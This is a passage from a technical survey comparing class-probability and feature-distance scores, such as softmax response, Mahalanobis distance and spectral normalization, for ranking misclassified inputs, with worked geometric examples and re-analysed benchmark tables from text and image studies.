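The method needs a few hundred to a few thousand predictions that someone has marked as right or wrong. A pair of labels gets a high weight if the product of the two labels' probabilities tends to be larger for wrong predictions than for right ones.

Suppose an assistant often errs when its probability is split between alarm and calendar, but seldom when it is split between alarm and weather. The first pair might have a weight of 1 and the second 0.2. A text with 90% for alarm and 10% for calendar scores 0.18, and one with 90% for alarm and 10% for weather scores 0.036. Softmax response is 0.1 for both.

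In tests on images, Dadalto and colleagues set each score's threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions. Their score accepted the fewest errors in 11 of 20 experiments, while AUROC was similar across methods. With only two labels, such as positive and negative, there is a single weight, so the score ranks texts exactly as softmax response does and has no advantage over it.

In the earlier two-class example, the far point (2, 6) and the centre of the calendar class (2, 0) receive identical probabilities. A formula that uses only those probabilities cannot tell the two points apart, however much labelled data it learns from. Temperature scaling and more precise arithmetic do not help either. A different training method might give the far point different probabilities, but otherwise the system needs information from the features to distinguish the points.

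Those who favour class probability can reply that such cases are too rare to decide which score is better. Zhu and colleagues argue that most inputs to a deployed system belong to known classes and that ordinary errors are widespread among them. Jaeger and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most applications to assume that failures come only from new classes. Both points are plausible, but neither paper measures the traffic of a deployed system. In the CLINC150 test set, 18% of requests are unsupported, well above the 6% at which the two scores tie in the invented example. But a benchmark's creators choose that proportion, so it is weak evidence of how often users make unsupported requests.

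The proportion can also change after deployment. If a company adds a product that its assistant was not trained to handle, many users may ask about it in similar words, and the classifier may confidently give all of their requests the same wrong label. Softmax response would then miss most of these errors, even if it had worked well the month before.

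## Where misclassified texts lie in the feature space

The three views differ first on where errors on familiar text lie among the features of the training texts. Researchers who want two scores expect most errors where classes overlap. Many training texts lie there too, so the density is high and only another score can find the errors. Those who rely on one distance score hope that training will leave hard texts in nearly empty gaps between compact classes. Those who favour class probability need most errors to lie near the region between two classes, but it hardly matters to them whether that region is crowded or empty.

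### Between classes, outside them, or inside the wrong one

Some misclassified texts lie *between two classes*, and their features fit both labels about equally well. Class probability detects these errors because the two labels get similar probabilities. Distance detects them only if few training texts lie nearby.

In an error *outside all classes*, the text's features are unlike those of any training text. This can happen with familiar text as well as unfamiliar text. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) points out that a model can also lack knowledge about parts of its own domain that the training data cover only sparsely. A rare way of asking for an alarm might be an example. Distance detects such errors, but class probability misses them unless the text lies near a boundary between classes.

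A misclassified text *deep inside the wrong class*, such as a calendar request near the centre of the alarm class, has the features of a typical member of that class, so neither score detects the error. Misleading cues are one possible cause. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) describes two text datasets with such cues. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, negation words in the second sentence are correlated with the label "contradiction". In CivilComments, a set of online comments, mentions of race, gender or religion are correlated with the toxicity label. A classifier that relies on such a cue can have high average accuracy and still do no better than guessing on texts for which the cue is wrong. Some of those texts may lie deep inside the wrong class, though low accuracy alone doesn't show this. Both scores also miss apparent errors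 caused by wrong labels in the test set, where the classifier is confidently right but the evaluation counts an error.

Experiments with artificial data suggest that misclassified inputs often lie between classes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) trained classifiers to recognize pictures of curves that cross themselves. About 53% of the misclassified pictures lay very close to the true boundary between the two classes, compared with 6% of ordinary pictures. The other errors lay farther away, and a picture near the true boundary is not necessarily near the boundary the classifier learned. Malinin and colleagues trained networks on three classes arranged in noisy, overlapping spirals. Single networks were wrong 13.2% of the time on average, and combining 100 of them only lowered this to 12.4%. Most of the remaining errors probably come from the overlap, which adding more networks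 cannot remove.

### An illustration with 768 directions

Whether distance can detect an error between two classes depends on how far apart the classes are and how many features the network computes. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the features of each follow a Gaussian distribution with a variance of one in each of 768 independent directions. Real features are less regular, but the Mahalanobis distance rescales them to have a variance of one in every direction, a step known as *whitening*. A direction in which the training texts hardly differ then counts as much as one that separates the classes.

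The squared distance of a training text from its own class centre is now a sum of 768 squared standard normal numbers, so it follows a chi-squared distribution. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* uses this fact to turn distances into probabilities. With $d$ directions, the distribution has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The squared distances of training texts therefore average 768, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1536}$, or about 39.

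If the class centres are $\Delta$ apart, a text on the boundary is $\Delta/2$ from each of them along the direction that separates the classes. This contributes $\Delta^2/4$ to its squared distance, where a typical text has an average contribution of 1. In the other 767 directions, the two texts vary equally. For large $d$, the chance that the boundary text has the larger distance is therefore about

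$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2/4 - 1}{2\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With centres 4 apart, the boundary text's squared distance is only 3 higher on average, which is tiny next to a standard deviation of 39. With centres 20 apart, it is 99 higher. The table also shows the effect of using fewer directions, provided that they include the one that separates the classes.

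| Directions | AUROC, centres 4 apart | AUROC, centres 20 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.68 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.56 | above 0.99 |
| 768 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Class probability does not have this problem. If $t$ is a text's position along the separating direction, measured from the boundary, the log-odds are $\Delta \cdot t$. The other 767 directions cancel out, as height did in the earlier two-class example.

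Misclassified texts lie slightly past the boundary, so they are a little nearer to the centre of the wrong class. When the centres are 4 standard deviations apart, the best possible classifier gets 2.3% of texts wrong. Softmax response detects these errors with an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with about 0.51 for distance.

### Compact classes and the texts between them

The result for centres 20 apart seems to support the view that one distance score is enough if training makes the classes compact, as the metric regularizer is meant to do.

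However, the Gaussians in the illustration cannot produce the errors that distance would detect. Their centres are 20 apart, so the classifier would get a text wrong only if it lay at least ten standard deviations from its own centre towards the other class, which would happen to about one text in $10^{23}$. If test texts followed the same distribution as the training texts, there would be no errors to rank. Any errors must come from test texts that the fitted Gaussians do not describe.

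The AUROC of 0.96 applies if easy test texts stay inside the compact classes and only hard ones fall between them. If the test texts of each class instead spread five times as widely as the training texts in every direction, the classifier gets 2.3% of them wrong, as it did with centres 4 apart. A typical test text then has a squared distance of 25 × 768 = 19,200, and one on the boundary has about 19,275. All distances have grown by the same factor, so the AUROC is back to 0.52. Compact training classes therefore help distance rank errors only if most test texts are tightly clustered too.

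In the extreme form of compactness, called *neural collapse*, the spread within classes shrinks towards zero relative to the distances between class centres (*On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, 2021). *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) adds that the centres become equally far apart and the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest centre. This pattern depends on all classes having the same number of training examples and on near-identical inputs having the same label. In ambiguous tasks such as toxicity detection, some near-identical inputs are likely to have different labels, and many errors should lie between classes.

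Hill and colleagues measured the spread within classes as

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac1C\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance between the class centres. Lower values mean more compact classes. In the two-class illustration this equals $2/\Delta^2$, so it is 0.125 for centres 4 apart and 0.005 for centres 20 apart.

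Researchers fine-tuned BERT-base on CivilComments and MultiNLI, and image networks on two other datasets. On all four, neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of passes through the training data. Unequal class sizes might explain this for CivilComments, but MultiNLI has balanced classes. So ordinary fine-tuning on these two text tasks does not seem to produce the extremely tight class clusters that would most help distance scores.

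The result may differ for other text tasks, since Podolskiy and colleagues found tight clusters for intents. But they measured the angles between feature vectors, which are not directly comparable with $\mathcal{NC}_1$.

Earlier work that Hill and colleagues cite found that even where training features collapse, the collapse does not extend to new data. This could leave hard test texts in the gaps between classes, but it could also spread out all test texts, as in the unfavourable example. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) gives a reason to hope for the first outcome. Practical networks typically do not reach exact collapse, partly because their deep layers cannot arbitrarily change features that are still far from collapse when they reach those layers. By the same reasoning, the last layers might move a hard test text only part of the way towards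 a class. This is an inference from the paper's theory, and testing it would require measuring where misclassified texts lie.

### Two studies of image classifiers' mistakes

Two studies of image classifiers measured this, and their results seem to conflict. Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, found that distance ranked mistakes less well than softmax did. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, found that mistakes tend to have low feature density, and they recommend density as a single tool for several kinds of failure.

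Ramalho and Miranda used Inception-ResNet-v2, a network already trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They stored the features of 1.2 million training images and compared each test image with them in several ways. One score was the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of the predicted class. Another was the average distance to the 200 nearest training images. A third was the number of those 200 neighbours that had the predicted label, regardless of their distance. The table gives the AUROC for detecting mistakes on the standard validation images, on a newer set of photographs of the same classes (ImageNet-V2), and on corrupted images (ImageNet-C).

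| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to neighbours | Neighbours with the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard validation set | 0.844 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.818 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.826 | 0.798 | 0.781 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.844 |

Distance detects misclassified images at well above chance in every row, and these images lie farther from their neighbours on average than correctly classified ones. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that distance does worse than softmax because most test images lie close to the training set, and many of the network's mistakes lie between classes, where it cannot tell them apart.

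Two patterns in the table fit this explanation. Counting the neighbours' labels works better than measuring the distance to those neighbours, as expected if many mistakes lie in crowded regions with mixed labels. Softmax's lead over Mahalanobis distance also shrinks as the test images become less like the training images. It falls from 0.058 on the standard images to 0.006 on the corrupted ones, where more of the mistakes should lie outside all classes.

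Distance still contains some information that softmax lacks. Ramalho and Miranda trained a small network to predict mistakes from the softmax confidence and the neighbours' features and labels. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on the standard validation set, which is only 0.018 higher than softmax alone but gives some support for combining scores.

Shao and colleagues studied two CIFAR-100 classifiers, a Wide ResNet with 80% accuracy and a DenseNet with 73%. They fitted a mixture of 100 Gaussians to the training features without using class labels, ignoring covariances between features. Correctly and incorrectly classified test images had different feature densities ($p = 1.9 \times 10^{-13}$).

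A p-value can be tiny even when density ranks mistakes poorly. With CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, an AUROC of just 0.55 would give a p-value of about this size. Shao and colleagues also tested a density model of the raw pixels. Its p-value was $8.6 \times 10^{-5}$, although they describe its densities for correctly and incorrectly classified images as almost indistinguishable.

They also compared feature density with softmax. On the Wide ResNet, density ranked mistakes about as well as softmax with temperature scaling. On the DenseNet it did worse, which they attribute to softmax working better because this less accurate network was less overconfident. Yet the DenseNet was also where density had the larger advantage in detecting unfamiliar images. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, density had an AUROC of 0.957 on the DenseNet, compared with 0.806 for softmax. On the Wide ResNet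 the values were 0.814 and 0.786. With only two networks this may be a coincidence, but it resembles the pattern reported for text.

In all the studies, mistakes lie in sparser regions on average, but the results differ on whether this is enough for the scores to match softmax. Even Shao and colleagues found that it was on only one of their two networks. The results may differ partly because of the scores, since a mixture fitted without labels can use several Gaussians for one class, while the Mahalanobis distance uses a single centre. Training may also contribute. The ImageNet network still misclassified some of its training images, whereas the CIFAR-100 networks trained for 200 or 300 passes and probably fitted theirs almost perfectly. That would favour compact classes, but Shao and colleagues did not report how compact the classes were.

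### Which directions the distance counts

In the illustration, distance ranked boundary texts poorly because 767 irrelevant directions outweighed the one relevant direction. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the same problem in detecting unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. When they gave CIFAR-10 images to a CIFAR-100 classifier, the images differed clearly from the familiar ones in the 120 directions with the most variance, but hardly at all in the rest. The distance sums all directions with equal weight, and its AUROC was only 0.75.

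They reproduced the problem with artificial data in 1,024 dimensions. Two familiar classes and two unfamiliar ones differed only in the first dimension, where the unfamiliar points lay eight standard deviations from the nearest familiar centre. This added 64 to an average squared distance of 1,024. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83, as a calculation like the one above predicts.

Their remedy is the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, the class-wise distance minus the marginal one:

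$$u_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_c\left[d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x)\right]$$

Here $d_c^2$ is the squared distance to the centre of class $c$, and $d_0^2$ is the squared distance to the overall centre, using the overall covariance. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. The AUROC rose to 1.00 on the artificial data and from 0.75 to 0.81 on the images.

Ren and colleagues tested relative distance only on unfamiliar input, but the geometry suggests that it should also rank errors between classes better than plain distance does. In the illustration, with 768 directions and centres 4 apart, its AUROC for ranking errors is about 0.95, compared with 0.96 for softmax response and 0.51 for plain distance.

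Relative distance also has a weakness of class probability. In the earlier two-class example, it is −0.8 at both the far point (2, 6) and the calendar centre (2, 0), because it does not depend on height. Unlike softmax response, it still flags points far out along the separating direction, such as (20, 0), where it is 244.

*Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation* shows this trade-off on real images and tries to avoid it by splitting the features. A small extra network transforms them so that one part can predict the class and the other contains as little class information as possible. On CIFAR-10, the class-relevant part predicted the class with 96.1% accuracy and the class-irrelevant part with 11.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The table gives the AUROC for detecting two kinds of unfamiliar images.

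| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, all features | 0.980 | 0.758 |
| Relative distance | 0.954 | 0.910 |
| Distance, class-relevant part | 0.961 | 0.905 |
| Distance, class-irrelevant part | 0.981 | 0.761 |
| Both parts added with equal weight | 0.984 | 0.900 |

CIFAR-100 contains photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but of other objects, so class-relevant features are more useful for detecting them. House numbers also differ in general appearance, and class-irrelevant features detect them slightly better. Misclassified inputs should resemble the CIFAR-100 photographs, since the difficulty is in telling labels apart. Class-irrelevant features contain almost no information about labels, so they can help detect errors only if unusual-looking inputs are also harder to classify.

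A simpler method keeps only the directions in which the features vary most. *Gaussian Latent Representations* did this for a CIFAR-10 network, where 12 directions accounted for 95% of the variance. Using only these raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.583 to 0.813. But the directions with the most variance aren't necessarily the ones that separate the classes, and the method may miss inputs that are unusual only in the discarded directions.

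For text, the choice of directions seems to matter much less after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues compared the scores on CLINC150, using BERT's features before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unsupported requests.

| BERT features | Distance | Relative distance | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.920 | not available |
| After fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

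They suggest that fine-tuning removes features that do not help distinguish the classes. The classes have presumably become compact enough for unsupported requests to stand out even though the Mahalanobis distance still gives all 768 directions equal weight. This is some evidence that one distance score is enough, but errors on supported requests may lie much closer to the classes than unsupported requests do.

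More training does not always have this effect. Ren and colleagues also trained a network to identify bacteria from DNA sequences. During training, its accuracy rose from 88.6% to almost 100% on training data and from 82.2% to 85.7% on test data. Over the same period, plain distance became worse at detecting unfamiliar bacteria. The AUROC for plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the AUROC for relative distance ended at 0.69. A developer who relies on plain distance may therefore need to measure detection as well as accuracy during training.

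Another way to rank errors is to compare the distances to the two nearest classes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the smallest Mahalanobis distance was not meant to measure ambiguity and suggests the ratio of the two smallest distances instead. In the illustration with centres 4 apart, the ratio of the squared distances is about 768/784 = 0.98 for a typical text and exactly 1 on the boundary, so boundary texts still rank highest even though the range is narrow.

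Such comparisons make distance hard to separate from class probability, since the log-odds in the two-class example were half the difference between two squared distances. *Classifier Data Quality* (2021) measures how close an example is to its own class relative to the others. With Mahalanobis distance, this measure is equivalent to the loss of a classifier that fits a Gaussian to each class. A score based on distances can therefore rank errors between classes well, but it does so by comparing labels, as softmax response does.

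None of these scores detects errors deep inside the wrong class when the true class is unknown. In *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used relative distance to rank ImageNet validation images by difficulty, with features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. A separate classifier got nearly 90% of the 500 images ranked hardest wrong. But their score measures the distance to the centre of the *true* class, so an image deep inside the wrong class gets a high score. A deployed classifier doesn't know the true class and can only measure the distance to the predicted or nearest one, which is small for such an image.

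## Whether normalization and training penalties improve the ranking of errors

How well distance ranks a real text classifier's errors can't be determined from the geometry alone. In 2022, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this on in-domain errors only, with and without the normalized layer and training penalties described earlier. Contrary to the usual pattern, plain Mahalanobis distance beat softmax response on all three text classification tasks, and normalization added little.

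### Distance and softmax on three small tasks

The study used two transformers, ELECTRA with 110 million weights and DeBERTa with 138 million. Each of the three classification tasks has two labels. In MRPC the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, in SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and CoLA about 8,600. SST-2 has about 67,300, but the researchers kept only a random 10% to imitate a task with little data. The test sets are also small, with about 400 items for MRPC, 900 for SST-2 and 1,000 for CoLA.

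The table gives the mean and standard deviation of ELECTRA's risk-coverage area over six runs with different random seeds. Dropout averages the class probabilities over 20 passes, and the ensemble averages them over five networks. Both then use one minus the highest average as the score.

| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 22.32 ± 8.08 | 17.93 ± 3.84 | 49.48 ± 3.71 |
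| Distance | 13.69 ± 1.25 | 13.08 ± 2.58 | 41.73 ± 1.45 |
| Distance with spectral normalization | 13.44 ± 1.28 | 11.77 ± 1.33 | 40.07 ± 3.62 |
| SNGP | 14.52 ± 2.48 | 16.08 ± 4.18 | 51.96 ± 1.89 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.38 ± 2.07 | 14.00 ± 2.20 | 42.95 ± 5.98 |
| Ensemble | 13.01 ± 2.57 | 12.13 ± 1.27 | 43.73 ± 4.25 |

These areas look like sums over the test set, so they are comparable only within a column. On MRPC, where the classifier was right 88.4% of the time, a random ranking would score about 46 and a perfect one about 3.

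The study also reports the reversed pair proportion, which is easier to interpret after conversion to AUROC. If $e$ is the error rate, pairs of one error and one correct prediction make up a share $e(1-e)$ of all $n^2$ pairs, so without ties

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\text{RPP}}{e(1-e)}$$

For MRPC the denominator is 0.116 × 0.884, or about 0.103. The reversed pair proportion was 0.0258 for softmax response, which gives an AUROC of about 0.75. It was 0.0188 for plain distance and 0.0185 for normalized distance, which both give an AUROC of about 0.82. These estimates assume all three had roughly the same accuracy.

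Distance therefore ranked these errors clearly better than softmax response, which uses a single pass. But Monte Carlo dropout, which uses only class probabilities, came close to plain distance on every task. Averaging the same network's output probabilities over several passes thus provided much of the information that softmax response lacked. Distance has the advantage of needing only one pass.

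SNGP, the other method built on spectral normalization, detected unsupported requests in CLINC150 well but ranked errors less well than plain distance did on all three tasks. On CoLA, it also ranked them less well than softmax response did.

### How much normalization adds

Normalization lowered the area for ELECTRA by 0.25 on MRPC, 1.31 on SST-2 and 1.66 on CoLA. These differences are within about one standard deviation. If we treat the six runs as independent, the differences are 0.3 to 1.1 standard errors, compared with 2.6 to 4.8 for the gain from replacing softmax with plain distance. On CoLA, the proportion of reversed pairs barely changed, from 1.96% to 1.95%.

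The results for DeBERTa are somewhat more favourable to normalization.

| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 19.42 ± 3.58 | 17.83 ± 3.89 | 64.05 ± 7.42 |
| Distance | 14.66 ± 3.65 | 12.51 ± 1.97 | 55.30 ± 4.70 |
| Distance with spectral normalization | 12.40 ± 1.14 | 11.10 ± 1.03 | 52.49 ± 1.44 |

Here the gains are about 1.5 standard errors each, and on CoLA the reversed pair proportion fell from 2.68% to 2.42%, or about three standard errors. All six comparisons across the two models favour normalization. Six coin tosses all land the same way only about 3% of the time, so the normalized classifiers probably did rank errors slightly better, though it is harder to say whether normalization was the reason.

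The standard deviations also exclude variation from the choice of test items, because all six runs used the same ones. MRPC's test set contains only about 46 errors, so a different sample of sentence pairs could shift every method's result.

### Why dividing the weights cannot change the distance

As shown earlier, dividing a trained layer's weights by their norm leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged. The same argument goes further and removes the layer's weights altogether. Let $x$ be the vector that enters the layer, $m_c$ the average of these vectors for class $c$, and $S$ their covariance within classes. The layer computes $\tilde h = Wx/\nu + b$, where $\nu$ is the spectral norm of $W$. The constant $b$ shifts a text and its class centre equally, so it cancels:

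$$\tilde h - \tilde\mu_c = \frac{1}{\nu}W(x-m_c), \qquad \tilde\Sigma = \frac{1}{\nu^2}\,W S W^\top$$

If $W$ is square and invertible, substituting these into the squared distance gives

$$(\tilde h-\tilde\mu_c)^\top\tilde\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde h-\tilde\mu_c) = (x-m_c)^\top S^{-1}(x-m_c)$$

Both $\nu$ and $W$ cancel, so the distance after the layer equals the distance before it. The trained layer therefore does not change the score, whether or not it is normalized. For example, if a text lies 6 units from a centre along a single feature with a standard deviation of 2, its squared distance is 36/4 = 9. If we divide everything by 3, the text lies 2 units away and the standard deviation is 2/3, which again gives 9.

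The equality can fail in practice. If the software computes distances after an activation function that follows the layer, the layer's scale affects how the function distorts the features. Software may also add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to make it easier to invert. This constant has a larger effect when the features are smaller, particularly in directions where they vary little. Neither effect comes from preserving distances between texts.

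That leaves the effect of normalization on training. Doubling every entry of $W$ also doubles $\nu$, so the layer's output stays the same, but the gradient with respect to $W$ halves. Normalization thus changes how fast this layer learns, much as a different learning rate would. That could affect the ranking of errors without making the features better at preserving distance.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) normalizes each feature vector by dividing it by its own length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). The divisor differs between inputs, so this is not a linear transformation, and it does change the distances. Three image networks were tested on 17 kinds of artificial noise image, with a false positive rate of at least 10% counted as a failure. Without normalization, the distance score failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 kinds, respectively. Normalizing the features largely fixed this.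 These tests measured OOD detection rather than the ranking of errors, and removing a vector's length could also remove information about how difficult the input is to classify.

### Different training settings

Vazhentsev and colleagues searched for the best training settings separately for each combination of dataset, penalty and normalization. This gives every version a fair chance to be accurate, but the normalized and plain networks usually differ in their training settings as well as in normalization. On CoLA, the plain ELECTRA trained for 8 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 4, while the normalized one trained for 15 passes with a learning rate of 0.00003 and batches of 32.

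With normalization, the area for softmax response was 18.83 on MRPC, 19.02 on SST-2 and 81.25 on CoLA, compared with 22.32, 17.93 and 49.48 without it. The change on CoLA was far larger than any that normalization produced in the distance scores. Normalization may have damaged the class probabilities, but the normalized model was also trained for nearly twice as many passes at three times the learning rate, which could have made it more confident in its errors.

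The study's best-controlled comparison of normalization uses ELECTRA on SST-2 with the metric penalty, which pulls the texts of each class together and pushes different classes apart. The printed settings for the two networks differ only in normalization. Both trained for five passes with the same learning rate, batch size and penalty weights. The area was 12.03 without normalization and 12.05 with it, which is almost no difference. Normalization could still help in other cases, particularly without the penalty, which may already have achieved whatever normalization would have.

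The researchers also chose settings for the normalized distance by its risk-coverage area on held-out data, but selected the classifiers behind the softmax baseline only for accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' image experiments showed that training choices with little effect on accuracy can considerably change the ranking of errors, so a baseline tuned for ranking might have done better. Softmax response had a large standard deviation on MRPC (8.08), which suggests that some of its six runs were much worse than others.

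### Penalties help softmax too

The table shows the areas for ELECTRA trained with the metric penalty or the confident error penalty, which applies to errors that are more confident than correct predictions.

| Score | Penalty | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | Confident error | 14.62 | 14.56 | 56.97 |
| Softmax response | Metric | 18.39 | 16.90 | 44.54 |
| Distance | Confident error | 13.61 | 14.10 | 42.50 |
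| Distance | Metric | 13.91 | 12.03 | 40.29 |
| Distance with spectral normalization | Confident error | 14.41 | 12.32 | 37.82 |
| Distance with spectral normalization | Metric | 12.04 | 12.05 | 39.37 |

The lowest area on MRPC, 12.04, is 46% below that of plain softmax. The confident error penalty alone lowers the area for softmax response to 14.62, which closes three quarters of that gap without any measure of distance. On SST-2, it closes a little over half of the gap to the best distance score. Part of this improvement may come from shorter training, since on MRPC the classifier with the penalty trained for 7 passes and the plain one for 12.

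On CoLA, the confident error penalty made softmax response worse, and the metric penalty improved it. With DeBERTa, both penalties made softmax response worse on CoLA, raising the area from 64.05 to 71.28 and 77.90. A penalty that works for one model or task may therefore not work for another.

The penalties did little to improve how plain distance ranked errors. The metric penalty, which should have helped plain distance most because it makes the classes more compact, lowered the area by only about 1 on SST-2 and 1.4 on CoLA, and slightly raised it on MRPC. In the search for settings, it also reduced validation accuracy on MRPC from 86.7% to 84.4%. Fine-tuning may have already made the classes about as compact as was useful. The penalty may also have compacted the training texts much more than the test texts, which would leave the ranking almost unchanged.

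The best combination also varies by task. For normalized distance with ELECTRA, the metric penalty works best on MRPC, no penalty works best on SST-2, and the confident error penalty works best on CoLA. Picking the lowest of several test results for each task makes a method look somewhat better than it would on new data, where the developer has to choose beforehand.

### Errors left after people check the doubtful cases

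For MRPC, the study also measured the accuracy of a combined system in which people correctly label the examples that the classifier rejects. The table converts the reported median accuracies for ELECTRA to errors in a test set of 400. The distance score in the table includes normalization and the metric penalty.

| Score | Accuracy, 20% rejected | Errors left | Accuracy, 40% rejected | Errors left |
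|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 94.7% | 21 | 96.8% | 13 |
| Distance | 95.2% | 19 | 98.5% | 6 |
| Ensemble | 95.6% | 18 | 98.2% | 7 |

If people check 80 of the 400 sentence pairs, choosing them by distance catches about two more errors than choosing them by softmax response. If they check 160, it catches about seven more. So although distance reduces the area by nearly half, the difference at moderate rejection rates is small. Monte Carlo dropout with the confident error penalty did best at a 20% rejection rate, with an accuracy of 96.0%, or about 16 errors left.

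The difference at 40% is more interesting because softmax response gave high confidence to the errors that remain at that point. Distance found about half of them. They could lie in sparse regions outside both classes, which would explain why distance detects them, but the study did not examine this. With so few errors, the pattern could also be due to chance.

### Names of people and places

In the fourth task, CoNLL-2003, the model finds names in a text and classifies each as a person, a place or something else by giving every word one of nine labels. The researchers again used only 10% of the training data. They measured errors for individual words and for whole sentences, counting a sentence as wrong if any word had the wrong label. The areas for words and sentences are on different scales.

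| Score | ELECTRA, words | ELECTRA, sentences | DeBERTa, words | DeBERTa, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 6.08 | 18.81 | 5.32 | 17.01 |
| Distance | 10.33 | 17.05 | 4.83 | 14.43 |
| Distance with spectral normalization | 7.21 | 17.29 | 5.06 | 14.67 |
| Ensemble | 4.16 | 13.93 | 3.23 | 11.77 |

With ELECTRA, plain distance was much worse than softmax response at ranking wrong words. Normalization closed most of the gap. The improvement is about two standard errors, but the normalized network also trained for 13 passes over the training data instead of 6.

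Distance may have done poorly because most words are not names. These words share a single label but have little else in common, so one centre describes them badly, and an unusual word can lie far from it even when it is easy to label. This can't be the whole explanation, since distance did slightly better than softmax response with DeBERTa.

The comparison is less direct for sentences because the researchers gave each sentence the largest distance among its words but added up the softmax scores, so longer sentences tend to get higher softmax scores. SNGP failed on this task, with an area of 56.43 for words. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to SNGP being designed to classify whole inputs. The ensemble had the lowest area in every column.

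### A second study of the same tasks

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues, 2022) tested ELECTRA on small samples of the same three classification datasets. It shares several authors with the first study, so it is only a partly independent check. It tested DDU's density score, which fits a separate Gaussian to each class, but not the Mahalanobis distance with one shared covariance matrix.

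Density ranked errors substantially worse than softmax response on MRPC when there was little training data, and on CoLA with 1% of the data (about 86 sentences). Kotelevskii and colleagues blame the assumption that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. Samples this small also cause the covariance matrix problem described earlier for CLINC150. But on SST-2, density was clearly better with the smallest samples, and the two methods performed similarly from about 1.5% of the data (1,000 sentences) onward.

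SNGP was no more consistent. It did well on SST-2, but on CoLA it matched the other methods only when trained on 10% of the data.

On MRPC, both SNGP and Monte Carlo dropout gave results similar to softmax response. In the earlier study, dropout lowered the area on that dataset from 22.32 to 14.38. The smaller training sets may explain this difference, but the difference also adds to the suspicion that the earlier softmax baseline on MRPC was unusually weak.

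The method that Kotelevskii and colleagues propose, NUQ, combines closeness to the training data with a comparison of labels. It estimates the probability $\eta$ of one of two labels from the labels of nearby training texts, giving closer ones more weight. The uncertainty score is

$$u(x) = \min(\eta,\,1-\eta) + 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\eta(1-\eta)}{N\,p(x)}}$$

where $p(x)$ is the density of training texts, $N$ their number and $C$ a constant. The first term is high between classes. The second grows as training texts become sparse, and it doubles when the density falls to a quarter. But it also contains $\eta(1-\eta)$, so it stays small where nearly all the weighted neighbours have the same label.

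NUQ matched or beat softmax response on CoLA at every sample size and did about as well as dropout. The NUQ paper uses networks trained with spectral normalization but reports that the method works well enough without it. A feature-space score can therefore rank errors well even with little data, but NUQ does so partly by estimating which labels are plausible for an input, as class probabilities do.

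Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices*, reused the 2022 study's code for distance and dropout baselines with BERT. They describe the improvements from such methods over softmax response as "not always significant". Their own score uses the pattern of attention between words because they think the final feature vectors do not contain all the useful information about errors.

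### Separating normalization from the choice of score

The most direct independent test of density as a score for errors used images. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) compared DDU and SNGP, which both use spectral normalization. DDU's score was the density alone, so this test supplies the result missing from the *probly* benchmark. The networks classified CIFAR photographs with increasing amounts of corruption and labelled each pixel in street scenes. The table gives the AUROC for ranking errors, averaged over five runs.

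| Score | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street photographs, corrupted | Simulated driving, changing light and rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Density in DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |

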